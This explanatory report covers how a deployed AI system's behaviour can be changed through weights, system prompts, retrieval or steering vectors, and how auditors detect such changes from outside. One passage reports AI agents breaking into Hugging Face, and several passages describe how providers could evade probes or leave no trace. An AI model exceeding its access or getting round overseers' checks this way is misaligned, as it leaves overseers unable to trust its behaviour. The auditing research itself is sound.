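# Which Ways of Changing an AI Model's Behaviour Leave an Audit Trail

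## The four mechanisms and what an overseer needs to know about them

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Organisations that deploy one usually give it instructions, connect it to stores of documents, and surround it with software that controls its inputs and outputs. The deployed system is the model together with everything around it that shapes its answers. Camargo (2026) points out in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that researchers who find a political or commercial lean in a chatbot often attribute it to the model or its prompt, when it may come from another part of the system.

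An operator can change how a deployed system behaves in at least four ways. It can alter the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It can edit the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. It can change the documents used in retrieval, which the software fetches and shows to the model. Or it can alter the activations, the temporary numbers the model computes while processing text. A user may see the same result from all four. An overseer is anyone outside the operating team who must check the system, such as an auditor, regulator, court or incident investigator. The overseer has to look for evidence of each kind of change in a different place, and sometimes there is very little to find.

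### One request from start to finish

In this invented example, a retail bank's website has an assistant that uses an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights so that others can run it. The bank runs the model on its own servers. A customer tells the assistant she has £10,000 she won't need for five years and asks where to put it.

The software first builds a prompt by placing the bank's system prompt, which might tell the model to be polite and to mention that investments can lose value, before the customer's question. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the system prompt as "silently prepended", and the customer sees only her own question. A system prompt can run to thousands of words and may not exist as a single document. The coding agent OpenDev, described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), assembles its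 system prompt at startup from separate text files, each with a condition for inclusion and a priority number. To reconstruct the prompt used on a given day, an overseer needs to know which conditions were true at the time, as well as having the files.

Next, the bank's software does retrieval: it searches an index of fund factsheets and adds the best matches to the input. Engineers use retrieval because a model's knowledge stops at its training date and retraining is expensive, according to *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026). The same paper covers routers, which send each request to one of several models depending on the request's difficulty or subject, so two customers of the same assistant may get models with different weights. A template in the scaffolding, the code around the model, then joins the system prompt, user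 message and retrieved text, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

The software cuts the joined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers combines these lists with its weights and passes new lists, called activations, to the next layer. The model then produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks the most likely token or, depending on a setting called temperature, a somewhat less likely one. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker. All four mechanisms work by changing these probabilities, which affect whether the reply mentions the bank's own fund.

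Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, happens before any customer uses the model. It produces either a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) or a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that loads alongside the unchanged model. A prompt edit and a new document both take effect while the software assembles the input, and neither changes the weights. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompts in general change only the context and the activations, and that whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends.

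Steering acts later, inside the layers. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to choose a concept, find the direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and add that direction while the model generates text. An engineer at the bank could run the model on many pairs of texts, one recommending the bank's fund and the other a rival's, and average the differences between the activations at a chosen layer. The result is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers *v*. In live use, the serving code replaces the layer's activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Setting α to zero restores the original behaviour. The paper compares the methods to movement through a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

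| Mechanism | Where it acts | Where the change sits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | In the weights, before any request | A model file or adapter file |
| System prompt | In the input, during assembly | Text in a configuration file, in code or in a database field |
| Retrieval | In the input, during assembly | A document database and its index, or someone else's website |
| Steering vector | In the activations, during computation | Running code, plus the list of numbers it loads |

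Besides these four mechanisms, Camargo also discusses code that adjusts the token probabilities after the last layer, just before the software picks a token. For an overseer, this resembles steering because it is part of the running code and adds no words to the input.

### Detecting, attributing and reconstructing a change

Detecting a change means showing that something about the system is different. Attributing it means showing which mechanism produced the difference and who was responsible. Reconstructing the system means recovering the exact weights, prompt, documents, code and settings in use at a given moment. An overseer can do one of these without being able to do the others.

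Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, met the problem while repeating an experiment by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. In the experiment, the system prompt tells a travel assistant that its site has a sponsorship deal with certain airlines, and the researchers count how often the assistant recommends a sponsored flight that costs about twice as much as the alternative. For OpenAI's model GPT-4o, the original figures implied a rate of about 71 per cent, but Maier and colleagues measured 45 per cent. They attribute the gap to further safety training by OpenAI between the two studies, since the name "gpt-4o" covers several checkpoints. That is plausible, but they inferred it from outside OpenAI, and nothing in the model's answers could confirm it. Even the evidence that the model changed is a little shaky, because it depends on both studies having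 measured the rate in the same way. Maier and colleagues' own first attempt had three faults in how they collected and scored the answers, each large enough to move a rate by tens of percentage points.

Camargo gives a short proof that outputs alone cannot, in general, identify the mechanism behind a behaviour. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that querying a system also cannot establish what its developers intended. They still regard query results as unusually firm evidence, because the results definitely come from the system under test. A well-run test can therefore tie a behaviour to the bank's assistant beyond reasonable dispute but leave open which part of the assistant, or which employee, it came from.

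Reconstruction requires the most information. If a court wants to know why the assistant gave one customer a particular answer on 3 June, a rough description of the June configuration is not enough. Ezell and colleagues list the exact model version, the full inputs and settings such as temperature and random seed among the things investigators need to re-run an incident. The seed matters because the software picks tokens partly at random, so the same model, inputs and other settings can still produce a different answer if the seed changes.

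Evidence of a change can be a record or a trace. A record is evidence someone deliberately kept, such as a log entry, a version history or a signed file. A trace is evidence that the change itself leaves in a file or in the system's behaviour. If the bank fine-tunes its model, the difference between the old and new weights is a trace, which exists even if nobody documented the change. The ticket in which a manager approved the training run is a record. Customers' screenshots and automatic server logs also count as records here, since somebody had to take the screenshots, switch on the logs and decide how long to keep them.

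Records can include names and dates, which traces seldom do. But the operator under examination usually writes and stores the records, and can delete them. Traces do not depend on the operator's diligence in the same way, though they need something to persist in. In Camargo's comparison of steering methods, a hidden prompt may be discovered through leakage or extraction, and retrieval may show through the retrieved content, while an intervention on the activations leaves no text in the input. The resulting shift in behaviour may still be measurable while the intervention is active, but once the operator switches it off, only saved answers can show that shift.

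### What different overseers can see

An overseer's access to a system determines how much of this evidence they can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts the usual terms for access from software testing to AI. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune the model. There are many levels in between, such as an interface that returns token probabilities. The paper adds a further category, outside-the-box access, for information about how a system was developed and how it runs, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

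Three kinds of access matter most for questions about a changed system. An outsider, such as a journalist, a consumer group or a regulator with an ordinary account, can only query the system and cannot tell which components it has, because black-box access hides the subsystems behind a single interface. An auditor with the model files can compare weights, run the model on a separate machine and inspect its activations. An investigator with the operator's records can read prompt histories, retrieval logs, deployment notes and staff messages.

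An auditor in one of these positions does not necessarily have the access that comes with the others. An auditor who copies the bank's model file and runs it elsewhere does not have the system prompt, the document index or any code that adds a steering vector. If one of those causes the behaviour, the copy will not show it. An investigator may also have extensive records but no model to test them against. Something close to this happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their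 report.

Most outside evaluators get less than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access to leading systems is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. It cites pre-release testing by the American and British government institutes as examples of deeper access. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

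The evidence is mixed on whether access beyond queries helps an auditor. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team restricted to queries did not. It is unclear whether the weights or the data mattered, since the successful team had both. In Goyal and colleagues' own experiments, the value of internal access depended on the task. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than internal access. For catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, internal access was decisive. This second task more closely matches the situation of an overseer who cannot take the operator's word for what is running. Both tests used small classifiers,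 so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a bank's chatbot.

### The bank's assistant begins to favour the bank's own fund

Suppose a consumer group sends the bank's assistant 100 savings questions in March, and the assistant recommends the bank's own fund in 20 of its answers. When the group sends the same questions in June, the assistant recommends the fund in 45. Customers have started to complain because the fund charges more than comparable ones.

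The suspicion has a precedent in robo-advisers, the automated investment services that predate chatbots. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) reports that their portfolios often favour the provider's own funds. But robo-advisers typically work from a short questionnaire and a fixed mapping from risk category to portfolio, and *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervisors can audit the documentation these questionnaires produce and test it against the firm's stated process. A free conversation with a language model has no such mapping to inspect. Camargo describes how a chatbot could show similar favouritism, with an undisclosed policy that makes one company more likely to appear while its rivals remain possible. He presents this as a technical possibility and has no evidence that major providers do it.

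The consumer group first has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as random variation between answers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, evaluated 1,536 answers to shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. If the answers are independent, a jump from 20 to 45 in 100 is about four standard errors, which is too large to blame on chance, but a jump from 20 to 25 could easily be chance.

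A lean also has to be measured against a baseline. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put investment questions to seven models of the time and used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the recommendations were. The index is 0 when every product gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a few products take nearly everything. The averages were above 0.9, with no sponsor in the prompt. Some of that concentration may be sound advice, since a handful of cheap, broad funds suit many people, but it shows that a model can favour certain products even if nobody at the bank has changed it. The June figure is therefore evidence of a change only when compared with the March figure.

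So something did change, and any of the four mechanisms could have caused it. The bank runs the model itself, so it can use all four. If it had rented a closed model from a provider, the provider would have had to apply any steering vector, and the evidence would be split between the two companies.

The bank may have fine-tuned the model, perhaps on transcripts of its own human advisers, who earn commission on the fund. An overseer would want to know whether the weights used to serve customers in June are the same as those used in March. If they differ, the overseer would want to know what data went into the training, who ordered it, and whether the March checkpoint still exists. The overseer would also need to ask whether the bank intended the change, because a model can learn a preference from the transcripts without anyone having planned it.

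Someone can also change a model's behaviour by adding a line to its system prompt, such as "where several products suit the customer, mention our own fund first". A short instruction may be enough. The ten open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average when the system prompt contained a mild sponsorship cue. The overseer needs to know the prompt's exact wording on each date, who could edit it, who did, and whether the line appeared in every customer's conversation or only some.

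A third possibility is that someone added a new brochure with a flattering comparison table to the document index. An overseer needs to know which passages the software fetched for the customers who complained, when the brochure entered the index, who put it there, and whether anyone has revised it since. The person who uploaded it may have been doing routine marketing work without considering the assistant. If the passage came from an outside website, the bank may never have held a copy.

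Finally, the serving code may add a steering vector whenever a customer asks about investing. The weights would still match the March file, and the prompt and index would be unchanged. The overseer would have to find out whether the code running in June contained such a step, which vector it loaded, at which layer and strength, and who deployed it. If the bank has since restarted its servers with code that lacks this step, the overseer would also have to find out whether any evidence of the vector still exists.

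## What tests from outside can show

The consumer group that questioned the bank's assistant in March and June ran a crude change test. Researchers have built much more sensitive versions, mostly for APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model. Developers who pay to use a model this way want to know whether the provider has altered it. An overseer can run the same tests without the operator's help, sometimes for less than a dollar a year.

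### Change detection as a comparison of two samples

The software picks tokens partly at random, so a model has a probability distribution over possible answers to any question. P is the distribution before a suspected change, and Q is the distribution after it. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. A tester cannot observe either distribution directly, so she collects a sample of answers from each and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that two samples would differ at least this much if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold set in advance, often 0.05, she concludes that something changed. A high p-value doesn't show that the system stayed the same, since she may have collected too few answers or asked the wrong questions.

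Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) frame the problem this way in *Model Equality Testing*. If the sample from P comes from the same service at an earlier date, the comparison tests whether the service has changed. The sample can also come from a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to serve, to test whether that claim is true. An overseer who arrives after complaints have started often has only the second option, because nobody can now question the March system, and the consumer group has answers from it only because it happened to ask at the time.

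In Gao and colleagues' own test, the model continues 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, and the test counts the positions at which each pair of continuations matches. If continuations from the same sample resemble each other more than continuations from different samples do, the two distributions probably differ. With about ten continuations per fragment, the median detection rate across several kinds of alteration was 77.4 per cent. In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers one particular model) serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

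They also fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and tested it on the unrelated Wikipedia fragments. After one pass through the training data, the test still detected the change more than half the time. Every request passes through the same weights, so training tends to affect a model's responses on unrelated subjects too. This helps an overseer who doesn't know what a model was fine-tuned to do.

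### Tracking log probabilities with a one-letter prompt

Some APIs return the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the most likely next tokens along with the text. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so it is zero for a token that is certain and more negative for less likely ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses logprobs in a very cheap test. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and save the logprobs of the most likely candidates for that token, usually 5 to 20 of them. They repeat the request several times.

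Logprobs vary even when nobody has changed anything, because servers process requests in batches of varying size and may route them to different hardware. The test therefore compares averages. For each token, it takes the absolute difference between the mean logprob in the earlier sample and the mean in the later one. The test statistic, S, is the average of these differences over all the tokens. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method fills in the lowest logprob in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.

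Here is an invented example with three tokens and four replies on each date:

| Token | March logprobs | June logprobs | March mean | June mean | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "=" | −0.49, −0.51, −0.50, −0.50 | −0.56, −0.58, −0.57, −0.57 | −0.50 | −0.57 | 0.07 |
| "y" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.10, −1.08, −1.11, −1.11 | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| "is" | −2.90, −2.94, −2.88, −2.92 | −2.80, −2.84, −2.82, −2.78 | −2.91 | −2.81 | 0.10 |

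S is (0.07 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.09. To find out whether 0.09 is large, the tester uses a permutation test. If nothing changed, the labels "March" and "June" are arbitrary, and any other division of the eight replies into two groups of four should give a similar S. There are 70 possible divisions, including the real one. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped reach 0.09, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With larger samples, the software tries a random selection of divisions instead of all of them.

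The probability of "=" fell only slightly, from about 0.61 to 0.57. A tester who could only count how often each token came back would need more than a thousand replies on each date to detect the change reliably.

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to measure how small a change such tests can detect. It contains 58 slightly altered variants of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all. They made each variant by fine-tuning the model (fully or with LoRA) on between 1 and 512 examples, deleting a fraction of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. A test's score is its AUC, which here is the chance that the test statistic comes out higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

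| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume that the tester sends each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The difference in cost is clear, but the lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Averaging over all the variants also hides a large difference in sensitivity. When the researchers deleted weights, logprob tracking reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions reliably detected the loss only when it reached one in 16, and model equality testing only when it reached half.

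The researchers then tracked 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. With hourly tests, a p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce more than one false alarm a day at each endpoint, so they used a much stricter rule, which required S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change in the table above would have fallen far short of that threshold, so the field study was far less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest.

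Even so, it produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looks trivial. The text of the tokens returned by the provider Chutes changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests an edit to the table that turns tokens into text. For the rest, an outsider knows little more than roughly when something happened.

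The method also depends on whether the provider returns logprobs. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there.

### Prompts where two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. Its method, B3IT, searches for "border inputs", which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

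At low temperature, the software nearly always picks the likeliest token, so a near-tie between two tokens can reveal a change to the weights that barely moves the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and a change to the weights raises one logit by 0.01. At temperature *T*, the probability of that token becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01/*T*)). At a temperature of 1, this is 0.5025, which is very hard to tell from 0.5. At 0.01 it is 0.73, and at 0.001 it is above 0.9999, so replies that used to begin with either token now nearly all begin with the same one.

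If one token had initially led by a full point, its probability at low temperature would have been practically 1 both before and after the change, and the same change would not have noticeably affected the replies. The paper proves a general version of this for almost any small change to the weights. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test also approaches zero when one token leads, but grows without limit when two or more tie.

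Rounding and the noise from batching produce plenty of exact ties, though in theory ties should almost never occur. To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep the ones that return more than one first token. They save 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and a later check needs only three new replies to each. On an enlarged TinyChange with nine models, this method scored an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, enough for a full check of fifteen requests every hour. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same price.

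The researchers found at least one border input for between 73 and 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they looked. In an earlier trial they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had begun redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The researchers could date this change from the replies, but the explanation came from the changelog, which the company had chosen to publish.

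Without such a record, a difference may have an innocent explanation. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests in each round and compares the replies with a baseline. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) in the next round. A small temperature change took 18 rounds to detect. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In that case P and Q differed even though nobody had changed the weights or the prompt.

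A provider could make much of this testing unnecessary by publishing a label that changes only when the system does. OpenAI's API has returned a field called system_fingerprint, which the company says identifies the configuration behind a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels over two months, always with the same prompt, settings and account. Even for dated model names, which are supposed to refer to fixed versions, the replies carried between 37 and 163 different labels per name. No label accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of the replies under any name. Logprob tracking found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints during 2025. The two studies cover different periods, but the label seems likely to reflect mostly server details that hardly affect the answers. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

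### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

An overseer with no earlier sample can compare the service with a copy of the model it is supposed to be running. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The tester sends each of 100 prompts once to the service and 100 times to a local copy of the model. She scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words fall, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the local answers to the same prompt. If the service runs the same model, the ranks spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 ranks in each tenth of the range. If they bunch together, the service differs from the copy, and a standard statistical test converts the bunching into a p-value.

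The prompts come from real users' conversations, so a provider can't easily pick them out and send them to an unaltered model. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that uses an altered model for only some requests, and averaged the detection rate as that share rose from none to all. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90, out of a maximum of 1, for three hidden system prompts designed to switch off safety rules, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits per weight. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate the test allows.

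These tests also detect differences that no overseer would care about. When Zhu and colleagues ran a version of model equality testing on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it flagged the service every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service 21 per cent of the time.

The rank-based test works only for models whose weights the tester can download. Relay services, which resell access to other companies' models, often offer closed ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check on which model was answering. On medical exam questions, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent, while the resellers' versions scored about 37 per cent. Zhang and colleagues caution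 that a lower score shows that the reseller doesn't reproduce the official service, but doesn't identify the cause. Answers that resemble those of another known model support a charge of substitution but don't prove it. An endpoint that passes once may also fail next week, since its owner can change the model behind it. *KBF* (2026), which presents another test for relays, leaves out methods that compare an endpoint with its own past because relays change too often to provide a steady baseline.

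*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the replies and access to the official service. It uses five questions with a short list of possible answers, such as choosing a number, a letter or a colour at random. Models give some answers much more often than others, and the favoured answers differ between models. The tester asks the relay each question 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the official service, using a chi-squared test for each question and then combining the five p-values. The test clearly distinguished substitutes from honest service across 240 pairings of 16 recent models, in which one model was claimed and another answered. For the four models the researchers priced, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

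They then kept the correct model in place and changed only its instructions or settings. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99 per cent of audits when a system prompt required answers in lower case or in JSON, a data format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 per cent of audits under every minor change, and all of them under some of the large changes. The test can therefore detect a hidden prompt on one model and miss it on another. For a customer checking whether the model has been substituted, these failed audits are false alarms. An overseer who wants to know about any undisclosed change would count them as correct detections, but couldn't tell from the result whether the relay had changed the prompt or the model.

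Miao and colleagues' test covers closed models, but a relay that learned to recognise the five questions could send just those to the genuine model. The rank-based test is harder to spot, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider who knows exactly how it works. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a simple behavioural fingerprint cannot prove that a system is the same one if the provider may have tuned a changed system to give the old answers to known probes.

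### Changes that these tests can miss

TinyChange contains only changes to weights, with no edited system prompts, new retrieval documents or steering vectors, so the AUC of 0.915 does not measure how well logprob tracking would detect those. The experiments on hidden instructions give some evidence that outside tests can work for prompts. There is much less evidence for retrieval documents and steering vectors, since none of the trials described here added either. The closest work to steering is Gao and colleagues' study of watermarks, in which code nudges the token probabilities so that software can later recognise the text. Their test detected the watermarks well, but a watermark affects almost every answer.

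The changes at the bank might affect only some answers. If the serving code adds a steering vector only when a customer asks about investing, the prompt "x" never triggers it, and the logprobs in June match those from March however many requests the tester sends. Similarly, a new brochure has no effect on a question that doesn't cause the software to fetch it. Fine-tuning is usually easier to detect because it spills over into other subjects, and a new line in the system prompt accompanies every message, even a single letter. To detect a conditional change, the overseer has to ask about the subject it affects, so she must already suspect that subject. The consumer group's 100 savings questions suit this case, though they are a poor general-purpose detector.

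The tester also has to query the right system. An API usually gives access to a model without the system prompt, retrieval and other software that a company adds in its own app. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. A monitor connected to the developers' API could have run throughout without registering them, because the modified prompt belonged to the version on X. The bank's customers have the opposite problem. They use the complete system, but a chat window normally offers no logprobs and no temperature setting, so neither of the two cheapest tests will work there. That leaves comparisons of ordinary text, which need many more answers. (There are also tests for whether a service is using one particular system prompt, but the tester needs to know the wording to look for.)

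On TinyChange, LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest change for every method to detect. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's small updates. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. But TinyChange uses a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step alters the weights. Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 500 examples at a rate a hundred times higher, and their test detected the change within the first pass through the data. An adapter strong enough to shift the bank's recommendations is probably closer to the ones Zhu and colleagues trained, though nobody has tested that directly.

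### Why outputs alone cannot identify the mechanism

If a test shows the overseer that P and Q differ, she will also want to know whether the bank changed the weights or something else. Camargo proves, with a little arithmetic, that she can't determine this from outputs alone.

Take the moment when the assistant has written "I suggest the" and the next token will name one of three funds. In March the model gives the bank's own fund a probability of 0.20, an index tracker 0.50 and a bond fund 0.30. In June the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. One way for the bank to get the June figures is to leave the weights alone and add a number to each token's logit after the last layer. For each fund, that number is the logarithm of its June probability divided by its March probability:

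- own fund: ln(0.45 / 0.20) = 0.81
- index tracker: ln(0.35 / 0.50) = −0.36
- bond fund: ln(0.20 / 0.30) = −0.41

Adding a number to a logit multiplies the token's probability by e raised to that number, before the model rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The own fund's probability becomes 0.20 × 2.25 = 0.45, the tracker's becomes 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, and the bond fund's becomes 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20. These already sum to 1, so rescaling doesn't change them.

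The same step works for any number of tokens and any preceding text *x*. Write P(*w* | *x*) for the original probability of token *w*, and Q(*w* | *x*) for the probability the operator wants. The operator adds ln(Q(*w* | *x*) / P(*w* | *x*)) to the logit of *w*, and the new probability is P × (Q / P) = Q. The only condition is that P must be above zero wherever Q is, because multiplying a probability of zero always gives zero. Language models give almost every token a probability above zero, so this condition is rarely a problem.

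A second bank could retrain its model until the new weights produce Q by themselves, with no extra code. Both systems would then answer every question with the same probabilities, so a tester couldn't tell them apart no matter how many prompts she sent. The logprobs would also be identical if the service calculates them after the adjustment.

This rules out any method that can reliably identify the mechanism in every possible system from outputs alone. A good enough test would still detect a change, since both banks differ from the March system. The proof doesn't show how often real changes are this hard to tell apart. It assumes that some set of weights produces Q exactly, and that the operator's code can calculate a fresh adjustment for every token in every context, which could take as much computation as running a second model. Camargo extends the conclusion to prompts, retrieval and steering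 vectors by analogy. But one sentence in a system prompt can't produce every possible distribution, so ordinary changes may well leave different patterns. For example, a bias that shows up across unrelated subjects would suggest fine-tuning. This is only a hint, because an operator can also write a prompt that affects many subjects or fine-tune a model on a narrow one.

With added assumptions, a test can identify the cause of a change, but the result then depends on those assumptions. Miao and colleagues also have a procedure that identifies the substitute model behind a relay. In simulations with ten answers to each question, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it assumes that the relay has swapped in a model from a known list. If the cause were a hidden prompt, the procedure would still return whichever model on the list fitted best.

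Camargo lists several kinds of access that can settle the question without such assumptions. One is reference execution, in which the overseer runs known weights on a machine she controls. At the bank, she could put the savings questions to the March and June weights on their own. If only the June weights give answers that favour the bank's fund, fine-tuning is at least part of the cause. If neither set does, she can add the June system prompt, then the retrieved documents, then the serving code, and see when the answers start to favour the fund. The result is reliable only if the files the bank hands over are the ones customers were using. Attestation, a cryptographic statement of which files a machine loaded, can help to show that they are.

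Another method is instrumentation, which means recording values at chosen points inside the serving software. An auditor can easily tell the two banks in the proof apart by logging the token probabilities as they leave the last layer and again just before the software picks a token. The probabilities will change between those points at the first bank and stay the same at the second. She would still need the first bank's deployment records to find out who added the code that changes them.

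## Weights: a change that stays in a file but is hard to read

If the bank fine-tuned its model between March and June, an overseer with the model files from both months can confirm in minutes that they differ. Finding out what the model learned is much harder, because a typical model has billions of weights and no single weight means much.

Fine-tuning usually produces other evidence too. An engineer collects examples, writes a script with settings such as the learning rate and the random seed, and runs it on machines that log the run's progress. The training software saves the new checkpoint at the end, and often several others along the way. The overseer could learn more about the purpose of the training from a folder of advisers' transcripts than from the weights. But the bank needs only the weights to keep serving the changed model. Unless the law requires it to keep the transcripts,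 script and logs, it can delete them.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, and two files with the same SHA-256 hash are, for all practical purposes, identical. If one weight in eight billion changes, the new string looks nothing like the old one, so a hash shows that a file has changed but not by how much.

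The bank can give its regulator a hash of its weights in March without revealing anything about the model. If the bank produces a file in June as "the March model", the regulator can use the hash to check whether it is the same file. A hash that the bank calculates only after customers complain does not allow this check.

A digital signature also identifies someone who vouches for the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program lists every file in the model, including the weights and configuration, with a hash for each, then signs the list with a private key. Someone who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered a file since the signing, the check fails.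 NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

An employee with access to the key could still sign a model that the company never approved. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes a partial remedy. The signer gets a certificate that names the developer or the training job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, where an unexpected signing would be visible. If the log is public, an overseer gets a record that the operator can't quietly delete. But the OpenSSF format also works with private Sigstore installations, and a bank that never publishes its model might well choose one.

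A valid signature shows that these are the exact files the signer signed. It doesn't show who trained the model (the signer may have bought it), what the training data was, or why anyone wanted the change. In an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif notes that file signing doesn't record where training data came from. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add data sources to their format, but as of June 2025 they had not yet done so. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a framework from an industry coalition, likewise treats signing as a foundation for tamper-proof records about models.

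A signature also can't show which file a server loaded. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers sign models, but that operators still have to set up the signature check themselves for when a server downloads one. The bank might keep a correctly signed March model in a model registry, an internal catalogue of versions and approvals, while its servers run a different model.

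### Quantized copies, adapters and undocumented parents

A hash can also change without any retraining. Many operators quantize a model before using it, and *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) points out that a hash comparison then fails for a legitimate reason. The maker's signature covers the original file, but the operator runs the quantized one.

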